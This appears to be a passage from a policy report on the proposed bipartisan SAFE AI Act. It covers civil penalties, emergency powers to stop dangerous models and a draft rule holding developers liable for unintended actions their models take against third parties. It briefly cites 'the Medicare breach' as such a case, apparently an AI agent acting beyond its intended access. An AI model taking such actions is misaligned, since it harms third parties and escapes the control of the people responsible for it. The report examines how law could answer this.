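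The SAFE AI Act, proposed by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, takes the opposite approach to state laws. When they published an outline on 19 November, Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states and emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Maloy stressed clear rules and outside checks (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Civil penalties normally go to the government, so they would do no more for victims than the European fines that Benifei criticised.

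The discussion draft of 2 December goes further and would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Medicare breach fits that description. The rule would give developers a reason to limit what their agents can reach during testing as well as after release. A small developer could still be unable to pay damages, so the rule would work best alongside compulsory insurance or a pool.

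Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and the only bipartisan one. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.
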